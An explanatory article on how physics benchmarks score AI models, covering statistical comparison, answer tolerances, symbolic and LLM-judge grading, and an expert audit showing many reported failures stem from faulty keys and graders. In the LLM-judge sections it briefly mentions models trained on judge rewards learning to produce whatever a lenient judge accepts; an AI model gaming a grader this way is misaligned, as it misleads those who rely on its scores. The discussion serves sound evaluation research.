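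When two models answer the same questions, testers can learn more by comparing them question by question. Only the questions that exactly one model gets right help show which is better. Suppose the model with 49 correct answers solved everything the other did, plus three more. If the models were equally good, each of those three questions would be equally likely to favor either model, and all three would favor the same one with probability 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%. So the result is weak evidence of a difference. It would take six such questions, all favoring the same model, to bring that probability below 5%.

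With more questions, pairing can detect differences between models that their separate intervals cannot. On FrontierMat's 330 problems, GPT-6 Astra scored 53.7%, with an interval from 48.9% to 58.4%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 47.6%. If the second interval is about as wide as the first, and we treat the two scores as unrelated, the gap is about 1.8 standard errors, just short of the customary threshold. Chen and colleagues instead used a paired permutation test, which repeatedly swaps the two models' scores on randomly chosen questions and counts how often the gap is at least as large as the real one. This happened less than 1% of the time, so the gap is unlikely to be luck. The same test could not distinguish GPT-6 Astra from GPT-6 Sol, which scored 51.4%. Pairing helps because much of the luck in a score comes from how hard the questions happen to be, and both models answer the same questions.

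### A recent low score

*PhysElite* (Xu, Gao et al., 2026) contains 11,586 problems collected from the training materials of 15 prize-winning school students in China. The best of the 18 models tested, Grok-4.2, scored 33.7%, while students trained for Olympiads scored 48.5%. Xu and colleagues concluded that leading models remain far from expert level.

With so many questions, sampling error is less than one point either way. The results contain a larger discrepancy, since Grok-4.2's scores in the five subjects average 31.6% when weighted by the number of problems in each. A reader should also check other things before calling the bank hard.

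- How the human score was calculated. Two or three students tried each problem, and Xu and colleagues kept the best result, whereas a model's score is an average. If every student had the same independent chance on every problem, a chance of only 20% to 28% would be enough to produce 48.5%. Students tend to succeed on the same problems, so the true average is probably higher than that, but a typical student may well have scored below Grok-4.2.

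- What the models could use. They had no calculator and could not run code, while students in the timed sessions had a scientific calculator. On a subset of 400 problems, with extra numerical and equation answers, access to Python raised Claude Opus 4.6's score by 15 points and GPT-4o's by 3.5.

- Which models took part, and with what settings. Claude Opus 4.6 came second even though it ran without extended thinking, the mode in which a model reasons at length before it answers. The older o3-mini, which received no diagrams, beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which did. That is surprising enough to justify a second look at the settings. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model on the corrected PHYBench sample, was not among the 18.

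- How much of an answer must be right. One problem, about a laser beam pushing on a tiny prism, asks for an angle, the components of a force, the power of the laser and the period of an oscillation. An answer counts only if all four parts are correct. A model with an independent 80% chance on each part would get the whole problem right 41% of the time.

- Whether the questions can be answered and the key is right. Xu and colleagues audited 800 problems and found no errors in transcription, translation or solution steps. But they were comparing the records with the source material, and they do not report that anyone solved the problems afresh. One published sample is a laboratory exercise: the solver must build a spectrometer from a CD, take measurements and find the temperature of a bulb's filament. The question supplies no measurements, but the reference answer is 2,940 K.

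- Whether the grading suits the question. Another sample asks for a distance to within about 20%, and its solution accepts anything from 10 to 17 cm. The general instructions to the language models that marked the answers allow only 5% either side of the reference answer, 13 cm. Xu and colleagues compared these models' marks for reasoning with experts' marks, but report no such check of the right-or-wrong verdicts behind the 33.7%.

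The bank's difficulty labels combine several of the meanings above. Xu and colleagues used the original problem-setter's label when there was one, and experts rated the rest from 1 to 7, considering the length of the solution and how much text a model produced in solving the problem. About a third of the problems are labeled easy, so a low overall score need not come from failures on the hardest ones. The students' scores fell steadily from easy to hard problems, but most models did worst on the medium ones, and four models scored over 10 points higher on hard problems than on medium ones. Xu and colleagues think, but did not test, that this is because the hard problems resemble official competition problems, which developers train models on, while the medium ones come from daily practice. If they are right, the medium problems are hard for models partly because their style is unfamiliar,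 and training on similar problems could raise scores without much improvement in physics.

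## How an answer is marked right or wrong

A grader has to establish whether two pieces of writing state the same answer, and a correct answer in physics can take many forms. It can make two kinds of mistake. A false rejection marks a right answer wrong, and a false acceptance marks a wrong answer right. If a model answers a share t of the questions correctly, and the grader rejects a share r of its right answers and accepts a share f of its wrong ones, the reported score is

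s = t(1 − r) + (1 − t)f.

Grading mistakes mostly lower a strong model's score, because most of its answers are right and a mistake marks them wrong. The same grader can raise a weak model's score by marking some of its many wrong answers right.

### Option letters

Multiple choice is the easiest format to mark, because a program only has to find a letter and compare it with the key. The program may still reject a right answer if the response describes the correct option without naming its letter. More seriously, a model can pick the right letter without solving the question.

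Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses at random among m options on the rest. Its score is

s = k + (1 − k)/m.

*Physics-R1* (Yang, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 79.7% on PhyX, a physics bank with four options per question, and 33.4% on PhysOlym-A, Yang's own bank of 500 Olympiad problems without options. Correcting the PhyX score with this formula lowers it to about 73%, so random guessing accounts for about 7 of the 46 points between the two scores. The rest of the gap has several causes, because the Olympiad problems not only lack options but are also harder and come from less familiar sources.

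Random guessing is the worst a model can do with a set of options. Ruling out one option of four raises the chance of a lucky guess from 25% to 33%, and ruling out two raises it to 50%. Sometimes a solver can rule out all the wrong ones. Qiu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *PHYBench*, reprint a question from GPQA, a bank of graduate-level multiple-choice questions. It concerns noise acting on a qubit in state ρ. X, Y and Z are three kinds of error, and the solver must choose the formula for the state afterwards:

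- A: (1 − p)ρ + (p/3)(XρX + YρY + ZρZ)
- B: the same as A, but with ρ² in place of ρ in the last three terms
- C: (1 − p)ρ + (p/4)(XρX + YρY + ZρZ)
- D: the same as A, but with ρ² in place of ρ throughout

The state appears only to the first power in any such formula, which rules out B and D. The weights must also add up to 1, but in C they add up to 1 − p + 3p/4, or 1 − p/4, so only A is left. A solver can reach this answer without using the four operators the question supplies. Substituting them gives (1 − 3p/4)ρ + (p/4)(XρX + YρY + ZρZ), which matches no option until the solver renames 3p/4 as p. A solver who does the calculation therefore has more trouble than one who only inspects the options.

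Guessing succeeds much less often when a question asks for every correct statement. Ansari and colleagues print one such question from CMT-Benchmark, with four statements about a model of a magnet. If at least one is correct, there are 15 possible answers, so a random guess succeeds 6.7% of the time, compared with 25% on a four-option question with a single answer. A solver who is sure about two statements still has only about one chance in four. But a dispute over one statement decides the whole mark. Here the original key listed statements (a) and (c), and the experts who repaired it added (b).

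For yes-or-no questions in CritPt, Zhu and colleagues apply the same principle by asking several related questions and giving credit only if all the answers are right. With five questions, a guesser succeeds one time in 32.

### Numbers within a tolerance

A numerical answer usually counts as right if it is within a fixed percentage of the reference. MatSciBench allows 5%, and the rule-based grader in *Physics-R1* allows 1%. In the 2026 revision of their PHYSICS bank, which now draws on doctoral qualifying exams, Feng and colleagues accept a number that is within 1% of the reference or equals it when rounded to the same number of significant figures. For an order-of-magnitude estimate, they require only the right order of magnitude. In CritPt, physicists set a tolerance for each problem, and exact results must agree to 12 significant digits by default.

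A wide tolerance can hide an error in the physics. An electron moving at a fifth of the speed of light has about 3% more kinetic energy than the classical formula ½mv² gives. A solver who ignored relativity would pass with a 5% tolerance but fail with a 1% one.

A narrow tolerance can cause an answer to be rejected over harmless rounding. In one problem from PRISM-Physics, a bank of advanced problems, a diver drops 10 meters into water. The speed on impact is √(2gh), which is 14 m/s for the stated gravitational acceleration of 9.8 m/s². Someone who rounds 9.8 to 10 gets 14.142 m/s, which is just over 1% too high. A plain 1% rule rejects that answer, while Feng and colleagues' second rule accepts it because it rounds to 14. *UGPhysics* (2025) points out that small differences from the choice of physical constants and the rounding of intermediate results can add up over several steps.

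A program that ignores units can reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. *Scaling Physical Reasoning with the PHYSICS Dataset* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a reference answer of 0.6 × 10⁻⁶ m and a response of 600 nm. The lengths are the same, but a program that ignores units would compare 600 with 0.0000006 and mark the response wrong. MatSciBench's program checks only the number, so it would accept an answer of 926 for the strength of the spring steel even if the solver meant 926 gigapascals, which is a thousand times too high.

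Some answers mix numbers with symbols, so a percentage rule doesn't directly apply. In another of Zheng and colleagues' examples, the reference is 10⁶(−1000α)/(2 ln 3 ω) and the response is −4.557 × 10⁸ α/ω. The reference coefficient is about −4.551 × 10⁸, so the response is off by 0.1%. Most banks would accept that error in a plain number, but a program testing for exact equality rejects the response. The printed reference is also ambiguous, since "ln 3 ω" could mean (ln 3)ω or ln(3ω).

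### Formulas compared by computer algebra

Computer algebra lets a grader check whether two differently written expressions, such as x(x + 1) and x² + x, are equal. PHYBench uses SymPy, a free algebra library. The grader first finds the final answer, which the model should have placed in a box. It cleans up the typesetting code, converts the answer into a SymPy expression, and simplifies both it and the reference answer. Then it tests whether the two are equal, partly by algebra and partly by substituting numbers.

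Each step before the comparison can fail on a right answer. The grader may not find a box, or the converter may not understand the notation. Even a perfect conversion leaves the grader ignorant of what the symbols mean. The diving problem also asks for the equation of motion in the water, where the drag is b times the square of the speed. GPT-5.6 Sol gave

m dV/dt = −bV²,

while the reference has

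m d²x/dt² = −b(dx/dt)².

These are the same equation, because the speed V is the rate of change of the depth x. A program that treats V and x as unrelated symbols cannot detect that. The answers to the problem's other parts also matched the reference, but PRISM-Physics's grader gave the response zero. Ansari and colleagues' reviewer called the two sets of answers identical.

False acceptances are rarer with this method. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a strict symbolic grader for mathematics that accepts an answer only if every stage succeeds. The grader made no false acceptances in a sample of 400 responses, which puts the true rate below about 0.75% with 95% confidence. A grader's settings can still let errors through. PHYBench's program assumes that every variable is positive, which makes the algebra faster but also makes √(q²) equal to q. If q is an electric charge,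 it may be negative, and the grader would then treat two different answers as the same.

### Expression Edit Distance

All-or-nothing marking gives a formula with a wrong coefficient the same score as a formula with no physics in it. Qiu and colleagues devised a finer score, the Expression Edit Distance, which measures how many changes would turn the reference formula into the model's.

The method represents each formula as a tree whose nodes are numbers, variables, functions and operations. Each operation branches into the things it combines. The reference answer to PHYBench's rope problem is T = (√6/18)P, where P is the weight of a ball. SymPy represents (√6/18)P with six nodes. A multiplication node joins 1/18, P and a power node, which represents √6 by joining 6 and 1/2.

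The program then finds the smallest number of nodes that it must insert, delete or replace to get from the reference tree to the model's tree. Dividing this number by the size of the reference tree gives the relative distance r. The score is

- 100 if r = 0
- 60 − 100r if r is between 0 and 0.6
- 0 if r is larger.

If a solver of the rope problem is off by a factor of two and answers (√6/9)P, one of the six nodes changes, from 1/18 to 1/9. That makes r 1/6, and the answer earns about 43 points.

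Physical formulas are often sums of terms with separate meanings, such as the contributions of a charge and of an external field to a voltage. Leaving out one term would be expensive if every missing node counted in full. Qiu and colleagues therefore charge

min(x, 0.6(x − 5) + 5)

for inserting or deleting a whole branch of x nodes. A missing term with ten nodes costs 8 instead of 10, and branches of up to five nodes get no discount.

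GPT-5.6 Sol answered the rope problem with T = P/(3√6), the form that the balance of forces gives directly. Multiplying the top and bottom by √6 turns it into the reference answer:

P/(3√6) = √6 P/(3 × 6) = (√6/18)P.

Ansari and colleagues report that the grader gave this answer zero. The wrong answer with the factor-of-two error would have scored 43 if the program had read it properly. The failure probably happened before the algebra, because SymPy automatically rewrites P/(3√6) as √6P/18. PHYBench gives zero whenever an error occurs in formatting, conversion or calculation, so a response the program can't read gets the same score as one with no correct physics.

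Partial credit has weaknesses even when the program parses every formula correctly. All nodes count equally, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not check whether a formula's dimensions are consistent, so an answer that adds a length to a time can still earn points for resembling the reference.

The finer scale is supposed to get more information out of each question. Qiu and colleagues report a gain of 204% in sample efficiency, meaning that 500 questions scored this way give as much information as about 1,500 marked right or wrong. They calculate this by comparing a score's statistical uncertainty with its size. Edit-distance scores are higher than accuracies, and a higher score looks more precise by this measure even if it separates models no better. In their results, Gemini 2.5 Pro led DeepSeek-R1 by 11.6 points on edit distance and 11.8 points on accuracy, with somewhat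 smaller uncertainties on edit distance. Edit-distance scoring helps distinguish these two models only as much as adding about 22% more questions would. The gain is larger for some other pairs, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3.

*CMPhysBench* (2025) extends the method to equations, intervals and matrices, which PHYBench doesn't accept as answers.

### Language models as judges

An LLM judge, a language model used as a grader, can often handle changes of notation that a grading program cannot. Feng and colleagues give their judge the question, the reference answers and the model's response without its private reasoning. The judge finds the model's answer to each part and marks it by written rules, without solving the problem itself. A wrong factor or sign makes the answer incorrect, and so does hedging between two answers. If the answer uses a different convention, such as Gaussian instead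 of SI units, the judge converts it before comparing, but only if the response states the convention.

Even an LLM judge can mark an answer wrong over a difference in convention. One question in Humanity's Last Exam asks for the force between the ends of a polymer that is isolated from its surroundings and modeled as a chain of n links of length ℓ, when the ends are a small distance x apart. The reference answer is 3E(0)x/(nℓ)², where E(0) is the kinetic energy when the ends meet. GPT-5.6 Sol gave a longer formula and added that for very small x it becomes −3E(0)x/(n²ℓ²). The minus sign means that the ends attract each other, as the question states. The judge marked the answer wrong, but Ansari and colleagues' reviewer marked it right.

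More often, LLM judges seem to err by accepting wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such errors, cites a judge that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. At those rates, by the formula at the start of this section, a model with a true accuracy of 90% would score 79% and one with a true accuracy of 10% would score 39%, so a real gap of 80 points shrinks to 40. Other judges err by rejecting right answers. One in the review accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

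Some judges accept responses that contain no answer. When the response was only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase, Llama-3-70B accepted it 80.6% of the time on average, compared with 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. A model is unlikely to respond like that on an ordinary test, but the weakness matters more when developers use a judge's verdicts as the reward in training, because the model can then learn to produce whatever the judge accepts.

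Testers can check a judge against another judge or against people, and Feng and colleagues did both. Their judge, GLM-5.3-Flash, disagreed with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 31 of 476 answers. In 29 of these, GLM-5.3-Flash had accepted an answer that the other rejected. Four human reviewers, who did not know which judge was which, sided with GLM-5.3-Flash in 27 of the 31, so the more lenient judge was usually the better one here. But the reviewers looked only at the disagreements, and both judges could have been wrong about some of the other 445 answers. *Checking the Checkers* suggests this possibility is serious, because the errors of nine leading judges overlapped so much that together the judges were worth about two independent votes.

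#### Rules first, then a judge

Many banks combine the two methods to save money. A program marks each answer first, and an LLM judge checks only the answers that the program rejects. This produces fewer false rejections than the program alone, but a wrong answer passes if either method accepts it.

The second stage can change a score substantially. In *StudyBench* (2026), the program accepted 739 of 6,720 answers from a small Qwen model, and the judge accepted another 1,753, which raised the score from 11% to 37%. The additional answers included rearranged formulas and ones that wrote Boltzmann's constant as k instead of k_B. Even if some of those verdicts were wrong, the program alone missed many right answers.

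Zheng and colleagues measured the accuracy of several graders on about 2,000 answers that people had checked. The program alone was right 38.6% of the time, and adding GPT-4o raised this to 58.6%. With a judge the team had trained on physics answers, accuracy reached 95.9%. The differences would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because the team built the test by having GPT-4o write equivalent forms of answers, which are the hardest cases for programs, and trained their judge on similar material.

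*Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) graded answers to a textbook bank in two stages, first with rules and then with a language model as judge. Between 83% and 86% of the answers went on to the judge, so the language model made most of the decisions, though the description "rule-based with a fallback" may suggest a mostly mechanical procedure.

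### The same answers with a different judge

Yang tested how much the choice of judge affects scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had marked the answers of several models on four banks of open-ended physics problems. Yang had Qwen3-32B, a model with freely available weights, mark them again with the same instructions. Qwen3-32B gave higher scores in all 21 comparisons, by 1.5 to 37.1 points.

The largest change was for Qwen3-VL-32B on PhysReason, a bank of multi-part problems, where it scored 25.1% with the first judge and 62.2% with the second. The same model gained only 3.6 points on the physics part of OlympiadBench, a bank of competition problems, so no single correction could convert one judge's scores into the other's. Some of the differences come from the banks. In PhysOlym-A, 13.9% of the reference solutions are marking schemes or figures that the original procedure treated as impossible to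 judge, but the second judge marked answers to those problems anyway.

Changing the judge also reversed a ranking. Yang had trained a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on physics problems. On PhysReason, the trained model scored 32.2% to Qwen3-VL-32B's 25.1% when Claude was the judge, but 51.9% to 62.2% when Qwen3-32B was the judge.

The comparison between the small model before and after training held up better.

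| Bank | Claude as judge, before and after training | Qwen as judge, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| PhysReason | 23.9% → 32.2% | 49.1% → 51.9% |
| PhysUniBench, open-ended | 35.3% → 37.0% | 52.3% → 52.5% |
| OlympiadBench, physics | 39.3% → 45.4% | 40.8% → 52.2% |
| PhysOlym-A | 8.0% → 25.6% | 27.0% → 40.2% |

All four gains stayed positive, so Yang concludes that training still helps when the judge changes. This is convincing for PhysOlym-A, but the PhysUniBench gain with the second judge amounts to about one problem out of 629. The OlympiadBench comparison isn't an exact re-marking, because the trained model's original responses were not available and Yang had to generate new ones.

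Yang also trained a second version of the model, rewarding features such as recognizable units and well-formed fractions as well as right answers. When Claude marked the PhysReason answers, this version scored slightly below the untrained model, at 23.3% against 23.9%. When Qwen3-32B marked them, it scored above the untrained model, at 53.5% against 49.1%, and also above the version trained only on right answers. Yang suggests that the extra rewards taught the model to write neat, nearly correct answers, which a lenient judge accepts. If so, changing the judge can reverse even a before-and-after comparison when the training changes how answers look.

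These results show that scores from different judges should not be compared, though they don't show which judge was more accurate. A gain of a few points means little unless the judge stayed the same.

### Remedies and their costs

Yang recommends reporting two scores, a strict one from rules alone and a lenient one from a judge. On PhysOlym-A, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 28.7% by the strict method and 33.4% by the lenient one, so the choice of method matters little for that result. On StudyBench the corresponding scores are 11% and 37%, which are too far apart to summarize with a single number. The true score may also lie outside that range, since a program and a judge can both reject the same unusual but correct answer.

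To look for marking mistakes, other researchers need every verdict, the judge's instructions and the models' responses. The published PhysOlym-A files for two of Yang's three training runs contain the verdicts but not the responses, so nobody can mark those responses again. Publishing solutions makes them more likely to leak into training data, which is why CritPt's solutions are private. CritPt's grading server returns only total scores, so Ansari and colleagues could not tell which of a model's answers the original grader had wrongly rejected.

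Testers can also prevent disputes by writing questions whose answers are easier to mark. CritPt's questions specify the symbols, conventions and units that the answer should use. The model first solves the problem in its own way, then receives a second instruction to copy the result into a code template. This keeps formatting demands from interfering with the reasoning. If a formula has too many equivalent forms, the model writes a short program instead, as in TPBench. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that such a grading system takes a lot of work to build.

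A simpler solution is to ask for a number that is hard to guess, as TheoPhysEval does. If each ball in the rope problem weighed 120 newtons, P/(3√6) and (√6/18)P would both give 16.3 newtons, and the grader would not need to know that the formulas are equal. However, a numerical answer doesn't show how the tension depends on the weight, and a model that derives the right formula but makes a mistake in the final multiplication gets zero, just like a model that never recognized the tetrahedron.

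## What experts found when they re-marked the answers

When a grader rejects an answer, the fault may lie with the question, the answer key, the grader or the model, and usually only someone who knows the subject can tell which. In September 2026, Ansari and colleagues published an expert review of six physics question banks. Faculty and graduate researchers, nearly all of them at Yale University, read the questions, the answer keys and the responses. The trading firm Jump Trading supported the work with a gift, and two co-authors work there.

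Three of the banks (UGPhysics, PHYBench and PRISM-Physics) draw on public material or resemble banks that do. Experts wrote the other three specifically to test models: CritPt, CMT-Benchmark (50 questions in condensed matter theory) and HLE-Physics (the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam). The team left out questions with images.

For four banks, the team saved reviewers' time by having GPT-5.6 Sol try the questions first and sending reviewers only the ones it failed. Reviewers saw a question from HLE-Physics or PHYBench only after the grader had rejected five attempts, and one from UGPhysics or PRISM-Physics after a single rejection. For CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, reviewers checked questions regardless of how the model had answered. They checked all 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark but only 56 of the 70 in CritPt, because the team did not have enough specialists for the rest.

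Reviewers gave each problem they found one of three labels. A benchmark error means that the question or its reference answer is defective, for example because the question omits an assumption that a solver needs and cannot infer. The other two labels apply when the question and reference answer are sound. A grader error means that the grader rejected a right answer, and a model error means that the model was wrong.

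| Bank | Questions tested | Questions reviewed | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGPhysics | 100 | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| PHYBench | 100 | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 50 | 30 | unknown | 2 |
| CritPt | 70 | 56 | 21 | unknown | 5 |
| All six | 622 | 356 | 194 | 95 | 19 |

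Of the 308 errors, 63% are benchmark errors, 31% are grader errors and 6% are model errors. These percentages combine two kinds of count. On the first four banks, every error is an answer that the grader rejected. On CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, a benchmark error is a faulty question, even if the grader accepted the model's answer. The 250 rejected answers from the first four banks are easier to interpret, and only 12 of them (5%) are model errors.

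Even that 5% is a minimum, because when a question was defective, reviewers labeled the case a benchmark error whether or not the model had also made a mistake. A response with bad physics therefore doesn't count against the model if the question was vague.

The faults also differ from bank to bank. On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, where a program marks the answers by fixed rules, they are mainly grader errors. On HLE-Physics, where a language model marks the answers, nearly all the faults are in the questions and answer keys.

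### Faulty questions and faulty keys

One CritPt challenge concerns the Kitaev honeycomb model, a theoretical magnet in which each spin interacts with three neighbors. The question asks for the number of lowest-energy states and their energy to three decimals. It sets the strength of every interaction to 1 but doesn't specify whether the spins are written as Pauli matrices, whose possible values are +1 and −1, or as spin operators, whose values are +½ and −½. Physicists use both conventions. Each interaction multiplies two spins together, so energies calculated with spin operators are a quarter of those calculated with Pauli matrices. The number of lowest-energy states is the same either way, but the energy has two defensible answers. The reviewer repaired the question by writing out the full formula with Pauli matrices.

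In a question from HLE-Physics, the fault is in the key. One observer sees four stars with equal angles between every pair. A second observer, moving relative to the first, sees stars 1 and 2 at 90° to each other and star 3 at 135° to both. The question asks for

(1 − cos θ₁₄) / (1 − cos θ₃₄),

where θ₁₄ is the angle the second observer sees between stars 1 and 4, and θ₃₄ the angle between stars 3 and 4.

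For photons from two stars i and j, with energies E, the quantity EᵢEⱼ(1 − cos θᵢⱼ) is the same for every observer. The first observer sees equal angles, so if we pick photons that have equal energies for that observer, the quantity has a single value K for all pairs. For the second observer, then, 1 − cos θᵢⱼ = K/(EᵢEⱼ). In the ratio that the question asks for, K and E₄ cancel and leave E₃/E₁. Putting star 2 in place of star 4 gives E₃/E₁ again, and the angles for star 2 are known:

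(1 − cos 90°) / (1 − cos 135°) = 1 / (1 + √2/2) = 2 − √2 ≈ 0.59.

GPT-5.6 Sol gave this answer. The answer key gives −√2, which is impossible because 1 − cos θ is never negative. According to the reviewer, the worked solution reaches the right expression but has an arithmetic error in its last line.

A PRISM-Physics question asks how long an electron was in flight and offers three options, but it gives no distance or timing data. The model replied that the time could not be determined, while the answer key gives 33 nanoseconds. A UGPhysics question asks whether a weakly damped oscillator can ever return to its equilibrium position sooner than a critically damped one. It can, because it may pass through that position early and overshoot, but the answer in the key is no. The reviewer suspected that the question writer meant settling without overshoot.

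Experts added statement (b) to the key for CMT-Benchmark's question about a magnet, and they also had to rewrite statement (c). In the printed version of (c), the correlation between two distant spins falls to zero exponentially. This is false because an external field gives every spin a nonzero average, so the correlation approaches the product of those averages instead of zero. GPT-5.6 Sol had chosen (a) and (b), which fits the printed wording better than the original key's (a) and (c).

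### What the corrected scores count

Ansari and colleagues dropped the questions with benchmark errors from the first four banks. On CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, they repaired such questions where they could and dropped three. They then reran the models, with a language model as judge on all six banks. The last column below shows the average number of questions GPT-5.6 Sol got right on one attempt, calculated by multiplying each of its scores by the number of questions.

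| Bank | Original score | Corrected score | Questions right per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| UGPhysics | 83.0% of 100 | 92.1% of 82 | 83.0 → 75.5 |
| PHYBench | 26.5% of 100 | 90.2% of 87 | 26.5 → 78.5 |
| PRISM-Physics | 13.0% of 100 | 94.6% of 74 | 13.0 → 70.0 |
| HLE-Physics | 47.3% of 202 | 78.7% of 116 | 95.5 → 91.3 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 61.0% of 50 | 87.2% of 49 | 30.5 → 42.8 |
| CritPt | 32.3% of 70 | 87.5% of 54 | 22.6 → 47.3 |

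The model gained more than 50 right answers on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, even though the banks had fewer questions than before. Better marking explains the gain, and the evidence that the original graders badly understated the model's performance is very strong.

GPT-5.6 Sol's score on HLE-Physics rose by 31 points, although it had about four fewer right answers than before. The score rose entirely because reviewers removed 86 questions, and the procedure made a rise almost certain. Reviewers saw only questions that the model had failed five times, so it had been scoring close to zero on every question they removed. Of the 116 questions left, the grader had already accepted the model's answers to 104, and reviewers ruled that it was right on four more. Repeating that performance would give 108 out of 116, or 93%. In the new run, the model solved 91.4% of the questions at least once in four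 attempts. UGPhysics shows the same pattern on a smaller scale.

This doesn't make the corrected score wrong. A question with an impossible answer key can't measure anything, and Ansari and colleagues point out that the model often solved the dropped questions correctly. But dropping a question means assuming that the model would do as well on a sound version of it as on the remaining questions. The model's score on all 202 questions would be 45% if it failed sound versions of all 86 dropped questions, and 88% if it solved them all.

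CMT-Benchmark offers some evidence about where in that range the true figure lies, because experts repaired 29 of its questions instead of dropping them. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered an average of 42.8 of the 49 questions in the corrected version per attempt. Only 20 of the 49 had needed no repair, so it solved at least 22.8 of the 29 repaired questions, or 78%. If HLE-Physics is similar, the model would have solved most of the dropped questions had they been repaired.

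#### Differences between models

The original PHYBench grader underscored some models more than others. It gave Gemini 3.1 Pro 46.5%, Claude Fable 5 39.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol 26.5%. After correction, all three scored between 87% and 91%, with GPT-5.6 Sol slightly ahead. None of them had tools on this bank, so the original 20-point gap probably came mostly from how each model writes its formulas.

The HLE-Physics correction may favor GPT-5.6 Sol, because reviewers saw only the questions that model got wrong. Faulty questions that only GPT-5.6 Sol got wrong were therefore removed, while those that only Fable 5 got wrong stayed in the bank. Fable 5 was 0.3 points behind before the correction and 3 points behind after it. With 116 questions, a 3-point gap would mean little even without this bias.

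Only the strongest models come close to saturating the corrected banks. On corrected CritPt, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 87.5% and Fable 5 scored 78.2%, while the open models Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B scored 66.7% and 28.2%, respectively. The bank still separates those models well, although part of the spread is due to Qwen3.8-27B not having tools.

### If accepted answers hid faults too

A model can be marked correct on a faulty question by guessing which convention the author had in mind, or by giving the same wrong answer as the key. Nobody reviewed the 104 HLE-Physics questions with accepted answers, so the audit can't show how many of those were faulty.

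Reviewers checked all 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark and found faults in 30. Before any repairs, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 30.5 marks out of 50. Only 20 questions were sound, so at least 10.5 of its marks, or about a third, came from faulty questions.

Suppose that a third of the accepted questions on HLE-Physics, about 35, were faulty as well. That would bring the faulty share of the bank to 60%, the same as in CMT-Benchmark. If the model got the mark for all 35 on every attempt, dropping them too would leave

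(91.3 − 35) / (116 − 35) ≈ 69%.

If half of the accepted questions were faulty, the score would fall to 61%. These estimates are probably pessimistic, since many faults do not change the answer. For example, a model that guessed the right convention for a vague question would still be right if the question stated it. So a two-sided audit would probably have produced a smaller correction, but the true score would still be well above 47%.

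### How far to trust the labels

Doctoral students in physics reviewed the questions from the first four banks. Two of them independently reviewed 196 of the 250 questions and chose different labels for 56 (28.6%). A third reviewer settled each disagreement. The other 54 questions had only one reviewer.

Two people who assigned labels at random, in the proportions of the final results, would agree about 47% of the time. The reviewers agreed 71% of the time, roughly halfway between that and perfect agreement, so any single label is rather unreliable. But most of the disputes do not affect the main finding. In 34 of the 56, one reviewer blamed the question or key and the other blamed the grader, so neither blamed the model. Only 22 disputes were about whether the model was at fault. If the third reviewer had decided all of those against the model, there would be at most 34 model errors among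 the 250 cases, or 14%.

The corrected score for HLE-Physics depends more on how disputes are settled, because 13 of them were over whether the benchmark or the model was wrong. The experts often had to decide whether a good physicist should have inferred a missing assumption. If all 13 were model errors, those questions would go back into the bank as failures and the corrected score would be about 71%. If 35 of the accepted questions were also faulty, it would fall to 60%. The original score would still understate the model's ability by a wide margin, but the bank would not be nearly saturated.

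The reviewers also had an AI-generated preliminary review of each case, which no doubt saved time. But both reviewers of a question could see an AI's opinion before giving their own, so some of their agreement may come from that. A language model may also be more likely to agree with another language model's answer. The team could have measured the effect by having some of the students work without the preliminary reviews.

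The procedure for CMT-Benchmark and CritPt was stricter in that specialists chose problems in their own subfields and had to outline an approach before reading any reference solution. But each problem had only one specialist, so there is no measure of disagreement. For CritPt, whose official solutions are private, that specialist also derived the answer that became the new key. Specialists could use AI tools if they verified the results themselves. A key derived with a model's help may contain the model's mistakes, and a similar model would then get marks for repeating them. The project team reviewed each submission, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

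### Why CritPt's score rose before any repair

GPT-5.6 Sol's original CritPt score of 32.3% comes from Artificial Analysis. Ansari and colleagues measured 82.6% when they tested the model on their 56 challenges with the original wording. Repairs raised the score to 87.5%, but the number of correct answers rose by only one, from 46.3 to 47.3.

Although reviewers found 21 of the 56 challenges faulty, the faults in the wording lowered this model's score very little. At most 35 of its 46.3 right answers were to sound questions, so it gave the answer the reviewers considered right on more than half of the faulty ones. The missing spin convention is a defect, but a solver who adopts the more common convention may never notice it.

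The rise of 50 points before the repairs therefore needs another explanation, and several things changed at once.

The choice of questions can account for only a small part of the difference. The model originally got 22.6 of the 70 challenges right on an average attempt. Even if all of those were among the 56 that specialists reviewed, its original score on them would have been 40%.

Tools matter more. Artificial Analysis runs the original bank without an agent harness, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. Ansari and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol with tools in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A model that can run code will make fewer mistakes in long calculations. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro had no tools in the Yale tests, and its score still rose from 17.7% to 54.6% on the corrected challenges. The choice of questions could have raised it to 23% at most. Repairs explain some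 of the remaining 32 points. They could in principle explain all of them, since experts repaired 19 of the 54 challenges, but that seems unlikely because the repairs helped GPT-5.6 Sol so little.

The marking and the answer keys may also explain part of the gap. The CritPt makers' program compares a model's final answer with a private solution, while the Yale team's judge compares it with a specialist's solution and can accept a right answer written in a different form. The makers' program may have rejected many right answers, as the programs for PHYBench and PRISM-Physics did, and some of the private solutions may be wrong. Some of the specialists' solutions may also be wrong in the same way as the model's. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in evaluation, which is fair if "evaluation" includes tools as well as marking. How much of the gap comes from each is unknown,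 because the makers' server returns only totals. The makers could find out by comparing their solutions with the specialists', one challenge at a time.

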